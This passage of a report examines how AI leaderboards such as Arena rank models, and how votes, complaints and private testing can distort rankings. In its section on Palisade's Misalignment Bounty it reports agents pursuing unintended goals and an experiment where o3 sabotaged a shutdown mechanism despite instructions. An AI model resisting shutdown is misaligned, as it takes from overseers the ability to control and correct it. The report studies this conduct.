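3. Estimate, for each vote, how much the gap between them would change without it.
4. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
5. Recalculate the scores exactly from the remaining votes, and check whether the rival has overtaken.

The last step means that any change the method finds is real, though it may miss some. On about 50,000 votes, it takes less than three minutes on a personal computer. These are the smallest removals it found that changed first place:

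| Contests | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, with expert judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

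On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls on the scores by the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, enough to offset 19 expected wins. Tamara Broderick, the senior member of the team that did the analysis, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

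The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the method searched 57,477 votes for the two that mattered most. Removing two at random would almost never change the ranking. The two leaders were also versions of the same model, released less than three months apart, so a buyer who picked the wrong one lost little. Basketball has a ranking almost as fragile, and people still treat its results as meaningful.

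The study does show that first place can be a matter of chance. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst positions compatible with the confidence intervals. If one model has 1,400 points and another 1,396, each give or take 6, both could be first. This deals with most near ties, but Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, and in some arenas a sole leader lost that status after they removed a small share of the votes. Confidence intervals account for random variation in who voted, but not for the outsized effect a few careless votes can have.

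Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were the most robust because it has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also covers only six models, and they found that rankings are more robust when the gaps between models are wider, so MT-bench might have been just as stable with ordinary voters. They recommend asking people how confident they are in each vote, which would allow low-confidence votes to count for less.

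Unequal numbers of votes are a further problem, since an old model may have fifty times as many as a new one. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of the data and checked their rankings against the rest. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had equal numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which ranks players in e-sports, was the most consistent when the numbers were unequal. Arena states in its April 2026 policy that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. But unbiased scores are only right on average, and the score of a new model with few votes can still be far off.

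### Agent Arena's random assignment

Arena no longer uses the Bradley–Terry model to evaluate AI agents. A person who asks an agent to build a website works with one agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and never sees what another would have done. Arena therefore compares the models across different people's sessions. It picks the main model at random for each session. A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average for an even mix of all the models. Recent sessions get more weight. The site doesn't name the model, even after the user gives feedback.

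Because the site chooses the model at random, each model gets roughly the same share of hard tasks, impatient users and badly written instructions, provided there are enough sessions. Models can therefore be compared without measuring how hard each task was. A user who always brings impossible problems is as likely to lower one model's score as another's.

In the original version, a model's score could fall without any change in the model. Suppose that users approve the work of three models 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The average is 60%, so the models' scores relative to the average are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with 80% approval is added, the average rises to 65% and the first model's score falls from +10 to +5, although its users still approve its work 70% of the time.

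GPT-5.5's score at its high setting fell from +10.7% when Arena's ranking started in June 2026 to +7.73% by 13 August (Arena, 2026). Several strong models joined the ranking in between, which may well explain the drop, but Arena's users or their tasks may also have changed. The two published scores aren't enough to separate these explanations.

On 18 November 2026 Arena began anchoring scores to a set of established models, so that a model's score doesn't drop just because the field's average has risen, according to its announcement as reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. In the example, the original three models could serve as the anchor, and the first would stay at +10 when the fourth arrived. A help page that Arena updated the same day still describes the old comparison with the average model. Arena also added six narrower indexes, including ones for coding, chat and tool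 use, and retired the signal for calling nonexistent tools because leading models now rarely call them.

Anchoring does not keep the meaning of the signals constant. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two changes of definition in the weeks before. Until 30 September, "steerability" measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a correction from the user. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The first agent would score 80% under the old definition and the second 50%, although the second left fewer mistakes unfixed. The new version scores every turn, so an agent gets credit for not needing correction.

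On 12 October, Arena also redefined the signal for failed commands. The old signal counted how many attempts an agent took to recover from an error, so it gave no credit for avoiding errors. The new one measures failures per command, as judged by a language model. Many models' scores changed. Both changes look like improvements, but part of the difference between one agent's score in September and another's in November can come from the new definitions. The Alignment Index has the same problem, because a stricter method in November raised most models' failure rates.

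Arena plans to apply the new definitions to old sessions and release the results, which is the right remedy. As another check, it could also keep one unchanged, downloadable model in the random draw for two years, with the same tools and instructions. Any change in that model's raw results would then have to come from the users, their tasks or the definitions.

### Where random assignment stops helping

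Some gaps arise after the draw. If a response is likely to fail and break the session, Arena may switch to another model so that the user can continue. This affects only sessions that were going badly. Dropping them from the analysis would make an unreliable model look better than it is, and crediting them to the replacement would make a reliable model look worse than it is.

Many users also finish without clicking anything. Suppose two models each disappoint half of their users. The first model's disappointed users click disapprove, while the second's are worn out by its long apologies and close the window. The first model gets the worse score. Arena could separately count users who leave without clicking and check whether some models have more of them.

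The larger limit is that a fair comparison on Arena covers only Arena's users. Their tasks range from sports schedules to an autopilot for an underwater vehicle, and few resemble a hospital's. To find out whether Arena's ranking holds for clinical notes, the hospital would have to assign one of two products at random to each appointment for a month.

How models rank may also depend on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions and controls when it stops. Arena designed its method to vary several components of an agent, but so far it varies only the main model. Its scores therefore describe how each model performs in Arena's harness. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of the model and the harness on results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Picking the best harness improved results about as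 much as picking the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found a smaller effect on success. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, and changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks. But the amount of text a model processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two models and three harnesses are too few to contradict the first result. For someone choosing an agent, the safest reading is that a model's rank in one harness is a reasonable first guess at its rank in another, but a poor guide to what it will cost to run there.

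### Reports without random assignment

People who file reports chose their own product and their own task, and this can reverse a comparison completely. Here is an invented case in which users report every failure, so that under-reporting plays no part:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uses that are hard tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 1% | 2% |
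| Overall failure rate | 8.2% | 4.6% |

Model A is better at both kinds of task, yet it has nearly twice as many reports per use because people trust it with the difficult work. The same thing can happen in transcripts that weren't randomly assigned to models. Transluce warns that its results don't reliably compare coding agents, because each model ran on a different part of the data.

Complaint rates also depend on session length. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on each turn, it will make at least one in about 10% of ten-turn sessions and 63% of hundred-turn sessions. A model that people use for long projects will therefore attract more complaints per session. In one week on Arena, about a third of agent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input, and 8% with a million or more. Dividing complaints by the number of turns helps, but models may also make more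 mistakes per turn as a conversation grows.

Answers also depend on things the user can't see. A chatbot with memory draws on earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. The operator's system instructions affect the answer too, and a company can change them overnight, as OpenAI did on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update. A complaint dated "late April 2025" could concern the flattering version, the same version with new instructions, or the older one that replaced it.

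A model's name doesn't fully identify what a person used. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,359 points on Arena's agent index at its maximum effort setting and 1,280 at its high setting. That 79-point gap was wider than the 73-point gap between the first and second models on the list. The maximum setting also took about four times as long per task. Who runs the model can also matter. In August 2026, Arena updated the scores of an image generator, Cosmos3-Super, to reflect the developer's own service instead of an outside host's. In July, it had recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. If a user reports on "Fable 5" without giving a date, the report could be about the model before or after 1 July.

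An analyst can try to adjust for these differences by comparing reports about the same model version, similar tasks and sessions of similar length. This can only correct for differences that someone recorded.

A developer can make a better comparison by assigning versions at random when it releases an update. Suppose it gives the new version to a million randomly chosen users, keeps another million on the old one for two weeks, and leaves the same report button in both. If users file 100 reports on the old version and 150 on the new one, the ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 1.9. Task difficulty, session length and willingness to complain are the same on average in both groups at the start, so if the difference is more than chance, the update must have caused it.

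A new model version could increase the number of reports by failing more often or by failing more noticeably. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering might reduce reports while doing more harm. To rule that out, the developer would need to read a random sample of conversations from both the group using the old version and the group using the new one. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but a developer could publish the number of reports from each group.

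### When a failure won't happen again

A developer who receives a report of a failure will usually try to reproduce it, but often can't. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* found that differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in answers' scores in its data from Arena. The other 91% was variation among answers from the same model, including differences between prompts.

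Suppose a prompt leads to a wrong drug dose 5% of the time. A developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. "We could not reproduce this" is therefore of little use unless the developer gives the number of attempts. A hundred attempts with no failure would be worth reporting, because the true rate is then probably below 3%, but only if the attempts use the same version, memory and instructions as the original conversation.

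Agents are harder to test in this way because they act on files and websites that may have changed since. To repeat a session in which an agent deleted the wrong folder, an investigator needs a copy of the folders as they were before the deletion. Better models may not solve the problem soon. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on 12 measures of reliability, including consistency when repeating a task. It finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

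A saved transcript is good evidence that a failure happened, even if no one can reproduce it. Reproduction is still necessary to work out the cause, check a repair, and compare how often two models fail on the same prompt.

### The context a report needs, and its privacy cost

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version and the way the person reached it. For a report to support a comparison or a fair attempt at reproduction, the minimum is somewhat longer:

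| Context | What it makes possible | Who can best supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product, exact model version and effort setting | Comparing like with like | The product |
| Date and time, with time zone | Matching the report to an update | The product |
| The prompt, the answer and the earlier turns | Checking the failure and trying it again | The user |
| System instructions, custom instructions and memory | Explaining why others get a different answer | Partly each |
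| For agents, the harness, tools, permissions and files | Repeating the actions | The product |
| What the user was trying to do, and what went wrong | Grouping reports by task | The user |
| Whether the user tried again, and how often it failed | A first idea of how regular the failure is | The user |

Hardly any user could supply the technical details needed to compare reports, because few people know which version of a chatbot they used and companies often keep their system instructions secret. A report button inside the product can attach most of these details, but the report then goes to the company the user is complaining about.

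The most useful items are also the most private. A conversation about a wrong dose reveals the patient's illness, and a coding agent's log may contain an employer's passwords. Memory can expose even more, because it can hold facts from conversations unrelated to the complaint. All of these items also contain information about people other than the user. The mother who complained about her son's delusions could not have attached his chats without exposing him. Removing names is not enough when a rare disease, a small town and a date together identify someone, and removing the disease may remove the detail that triggered the failure.

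Asking users for everything would also change who reports. People with the most sensitive conversations, such as those about suicide or abuse, have the most reason not to submit a report. The remaining reports would be easier to reproduce but less representative of serious harm.

It would be better for the product to give users a short receipt for any answer, with technical details but none of the conversation. The receipt could list the model version, the time, the effort setting, the number of turns, whether memory was on, and a code that changes whenever the system instructions change. A user could attach it to a complaint to a regulator or a charity, which could then see whether forty complaints came from one version or from six without reading any of the conversations. The regulator or charity would ask for a transcript only in cases it meant to investigate, say how long it would keep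 the transcript, and let the user black out passages first.

The regulator would have to trust the company's receipts or test them by sending its own prompts. It could not reproduce a failure from a receipt alone, and it would still have to guess how hard each person's task was. But receipts would let it sort complaints by version. If a fault appears in one version and stops in the next, an outsider can raise it with the company.

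## Manipulation, payment and selective disclosure

The errors discussed so far have mostly been honest ones, such as careless clicks and unnoticed mistakes. Some people, however, have a financial motive to change the results. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that customers, investors and AI companies treat Arena's rankings as credible evidence of quality, so a company can profit from a higher ranking or from bad publicity for a rival. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of careless clicks, but it does not stop deliberate manipulation, because manipulators can send more votes too.

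### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Visitors vote on these models, and the developer sees the scores before choosing which model to release. Variants the developer drops never appear on the public ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined who used this option, drawing on about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Meta was testing 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found no academic laboratory that tested any. Most of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

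Taking part also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model can keep the prompts that Arena's visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

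The researchers trained three versions of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share from Arena, to find out how useful Arena's data is. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
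| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data made the model much better at the kind of question asked on Arena but no better at MMLU. Arena made the fair objection that a language model had judged the answers on Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't measure success with human voters. Training on Arena data probably still raises a model's public ranking, but the experiment doesn't show by how many places.

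### How much luck adds

A developer can also gain from private tests without learning anything. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300 points and a standard error of 10 points. If it publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 1,315 on average by chance alone, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is typically 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

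| Equally good variants tested | Average gain, standard error of 10 | Average gain, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. It halves if each variant gets four times as many votes, because that halves the standard error.

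Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the bottom right of the table. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum in its 2026 policy, the same calculation would give about 19 points. Singh and colleagues had reported far larger gains from their simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to assume and had nothing to do with Arena's data.

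The two sides were partly simulating different things. Arena assumed identical variants, so the 11-point gain in its simulation comes entirely from luck. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that if variants really differ, finding the best one is part of a benchmark's job. According to The Decoder, the researchers answered that real variants do differ, so a developer with many of them gains more than luck alone would give. Whether that extra gain is a problem depends on whether the winning variant is better in general or only suits Arena's voters.

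Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and chance could easily produce a gap of 17 points when each score has a standard error of about 11. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so chance was enough to move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

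The luck no longer affects the score if Arena counts only the votes cast after the release. If Arena instead combined 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the inflation would remain, or about 9 of the 15 points in the example.

Some inflation would persist even if nobody tested in private, because the model at the top of any noisy ranking is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for benchmark scores that repeatedly draws random samples from the results and ranks the models again. They proved that it reduces the bias when models fall into distinct tiers of ability, but neighbouring models on Arena are often too close in ability to form distinct tiers.

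### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Arena. It ranked second, but the Maverick that people could download was a different model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the downloadable model to the ranking.

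The downloadable version of Meta's Maverick ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. Meta had entered a different version that suited the voters better. Choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good variants is very unlikely to explain a difference of thirty places, because it would add only about 20 points.

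Arena's adjustment for style corrected for only part of this. It lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouritism. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. The two sides' figures for the share of data that went to open models differ less than they appear to. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8%, but the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models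 brings the researchers' figure to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Here is how they compare with Arena's policy of April 2026:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers still see private scores first and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time | No fixed limit |
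| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Show most often the pairs whose ranking is least certain | Mostly equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also changed how it labels scores. Its first policy after the dispute (LMArena, 2025) marked a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The 2026 policy marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary, but it requires only "enough fresh votes", with no number, and does not state whether the older votes still count.

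The 2026 policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants a score shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena is now vaguer about how much data it will share. In 2025 it promised to share every vote behind the public ranking so that others could reproduce the ranking. In the 2026 policy it promises a "fraction of the data" and does not repeat the earlier commitment.

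Hays and colleagues propose a way to remove the gain from extra copies without limiting how many models a company may enter. Each developer would have to rank its own models. If the votes contradicted that order, those models would all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters a model and an identical copy, and ranks the original first. If the original gets 1,400 points and the copy 1,410, both end up with 1,400, so the developer gains nothing from the copy. Hays and colleagues proved that this method almost eliminates the benefit of copies, and in their simulations it made the ranking more accurate even when developers sometimes misjudged their own models. But the method covers only models that appear on the public ranking, so a developer could still test variants in private and withdraw the unlucky ones.

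### False votes

Arena hides the models' names so that voters can't favour one, but several studies have shown that this protection is imperfect. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated false votes on a copy of Arena's data that contained about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a high-ranked model by one place took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. Low-ranked models needed about 30% as many. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also found that hundreds of false votes among 1.7 million could improve a model's rank.

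*Leaderboard Hacking*, which used about 100,000 votes, found that false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total could move many models two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of real votes, which makes larger sites safer. At that rate, an attack that needed 1,000 false votes among 1.7 million would need about 3,000 among the 5 million on Arena's text ranking.

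All these results come from simulations, and in January 2025 Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would look like ordinary voting.

Arena uses software that blocks bots, checks that voters are human, and limits the number of votes from one network address each day. These measures make cheating harder but not impossible. Random pairing helps against cheats who vote only when the model they want to promote appears, since they must hold tens of thousands of conversations to see it often enough. But Min and colleagues found that false votes in contests between other models can also raise its rank, and cheats who use every contest need far fewer conversations. Requiring people to log in would make cheating harder still, though it might also change who votes and what they ask.

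A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In simulations, this caught careless cheats but missed those who took care to look ordinary. Publishing slightly altered scores made the careful ones detectable too, but made the ranking less accurate for everybody. The simulations did not measure the harm to honest voters with unusual preferences. A small group of them can look much like a group of cheats, so a strict filter could remove the voters whom separate rankings are meant to serve.

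Another defence gives less weight to wins by models that rank low. When *Leaderboard Hacking* tested this against developers who add extra models to help their own, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Outside AI evaluation, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated raters could fake agreement on Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. They also introduced countermeasures on the live system.

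### Campaigns of complaints

Researchers know far less about false complaints than about false votes. False complaints may be easier to submit, because anyone can name a product on a complaint form, while someone casting false votes usually has to work out which unnamed models wrote the answers.

Suppose a regulator usually gets 100 complaints a month about a chatbot, and one month supporters of a rival send 500 more. The number of complaints would rise sixfold even if the chatbot failed no more often than before. Comparing complaints with one another would not help much either. If the campaign concentrated on one type of failure, the reporting odds ratio for that type would rise sharply. If most of the campaigners belonged to one age group, that group would appear to suffer more harm, because its reporting rate would far exceed the limit the analyst had assumed.

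The regulator can't discard every organised complaint, because people also organise when something is wrong. The rideshare drivers who pooled their pay data through FairFare were organised, and the users who shared examples of GPT-4o's flattery were loosely organised too. The regulator would do better to investigate a random sample. If it asked for evidence on 60 of the 600 complaints and 12 held up, it could estimate that about 120 were genuine, give or take 60. The technical receipts described earlier would make false complaints take more work, since each would need a real conversation, but only the transcript would show whether the chatbot had failed.

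### What a bounty can show

Paying for reports brings in people with no grievance, but they will look for whatever earns the money. Palisade Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, ran a Misalignment Bounty in August and September 2025 for examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. It drew 295 submissions, according to *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025). Nine won prizes: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

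Each contributor sent a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment for the agent to work in. The organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in every environment. A language model then searched the records for misbehaviour, and people chose the winners.

The organisers wanted examples that would raise awareness of AI risks, and they judged entries on eight criteria. One was "viral potential", meaning the story had to be interesting enough for people to share. A winning entry also had to be new, show a threat that non-experts could understand, and take no more than two or three sentences to explain. The misbehaviour had to be spontaneous, do real harm, be possible for current or near-future AI, and not depend on impossible events.

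The organisers ran the entries themselves and published them, so a winning entry is good evidence that an agent can behave in a certain way under known conditions. Most user reports are weaker evidence. If a developer has claimed that its agent never does something, one winning entry that shows the agent doing it is enough to refute the claim.

The bounty can't show how common the behaviour is. Nine of the 295 entries won a prize, but that 3% doesn't measure how often agents misbehave across tasks. Nobody knows how many prompts the contributors tried and abandoned. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one example. The novelty rule distorts the collection further, because misbehaviour that people already see often would be less likely to win.

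Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that contributors could keep refining an entry until it met the criteria, and that this differs from finding misbehaviour that nobody provoked. They did not test variations of the prompts, but the entries are published, so a researcher could remove the suggestive wording from each prompt, run it 200 times on several models, and report how often each model misbehaves. The organisers cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown, though that rate applies to only one artificial situation.

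Payment does not always distort evidence in this way. Prolific's participants earned the same whichever model they preferred, so they had no financial reason to favour one, whereas bounty hunters earn nothing unless they find a failure that the judges like.

### Who pays for the rankings

Arena began as a free university project and became a company in spring 2025. That September, it started selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million from investors, and by June its evaluation sales were running at $100 million a year. Arena describes its evaluations as "rigorous, neutral, and community-driven".

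None of the studies discussed here found that paying Arena improved a model's score. Arena's conflict of interest is more likely to affect its rules. Private testing is useful to developers partly because bad results stay private. If Arena published every score, as Singh and colleagues want, some customers might test elsewhere. But Arena also has a financial reason to stay neutral, because few companies would pay for a ranking that nobody trusted. Outsiders could judge its neutrality better if it named its customers and released every vote behind the ranking.

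This work is hard to fund in other ways. Yupp, founded in 2024, let people use many models for free and hoped to sell the resulting evaluations to AI developers. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it had not found enough demand, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026). Yupp sought much the same customers as Arena, so a large crowd and a few paying developers do not guarantee survival. A public body such as the French government, which runs compar:IA, need not sell evaluations to the companies it ranks, though it may want its own national companies to do well.

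### Whether voting makes AI democratic

Some critics are more concerned with who benefits from crowdsourced evaluations than with who pays for them. *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao, 2024) argues that projects such as Chatbot Arena borrow the language of democracy while mainly serving AI developers.

Voters choose between two answers, a convenient format for training a model. They can't discuss the choice with each other, refuse its terms, or argue that a company should not build a product at all. Sarin and Bao think that people in a democracy need to be able to do these things, and that adding up isolated preferences is no substitute.

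The other argument concerns labour. Voters give their time and data without pay, companies use the results to improve products they sell, and the voters have no say in how those products work or where they are used. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, which lends this argument some support.

Arena's defenders can reply that visitors use expensive models for free, and that the published rankings help people who never vote. Arena says that private tests benefit "both model providers and the community". Its chief executive's claim that voting represents people is true in a limited sense, because developers and academics chose nearly all the test questions before such sites existed, and now millions of other people do.

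But influencing a ranking does not give voters control over a company. A citizen's vote can remove a government, while a vote on Arena can at most lower a model's score by a few points. Sarin and Bao are right about that difference, but it is an objection to the word "democratic" more than to the votes, which can be good evidence of which answer people prefer even if voters have no power over what happens next.

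Their remedies are harder to accept as they stand. They want evaluations to include deliberation and dissent, but they admit that this would take more unpaid time and so worsen the exploitation they object to. They also acknowledge they don't defend any particular theory of democracy, which leaves their proposals vague. The collective reporting that Dai and colleagues propose is more concrete, and would at least let people object to a system after its release.

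### Which safeguards have been tested

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking bots and limiting daily votes | False votes | In use on Arena, but with no published figure for how many false votes get through |
| Collecting fresh votes after release | Lucky scores from private tests | In use on Arena; the statistics support it if old votes stop counting |
| Looking for unusual voters | False votes | Simulations: catches careless cheats, misses careful ones unless the site alters its published scores |
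| Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models | Extra models entered to help another | Test on past votes: smaller maximum gain, slightly larger average gain |
| Making developers rank their own models | Copies of the same model | Mathematical proof and simulations |
| Publishing every private score, or limiting private tests | Selective disclosure | Only proposed |
| Checking a random sample of complaints | False complaints | Only proposed here for AI products |
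| Naming paying customers | Conflicts of interest | Only proposed |

The defences against false votes would be the easiest to test properly. For ethical reasons, researchers have not tried to manipulate the live ranking. With Arena's agreement, an outside team could cast 200 false votes from accounts on a sealed list, without telling the staff who look for cheats. Arena would then delete the votes before they affected any published score. If the staff and their software caught 180 of the false votes, the detection rate would be 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The team would also need to count how many honest voters the same defences wrongly removed.
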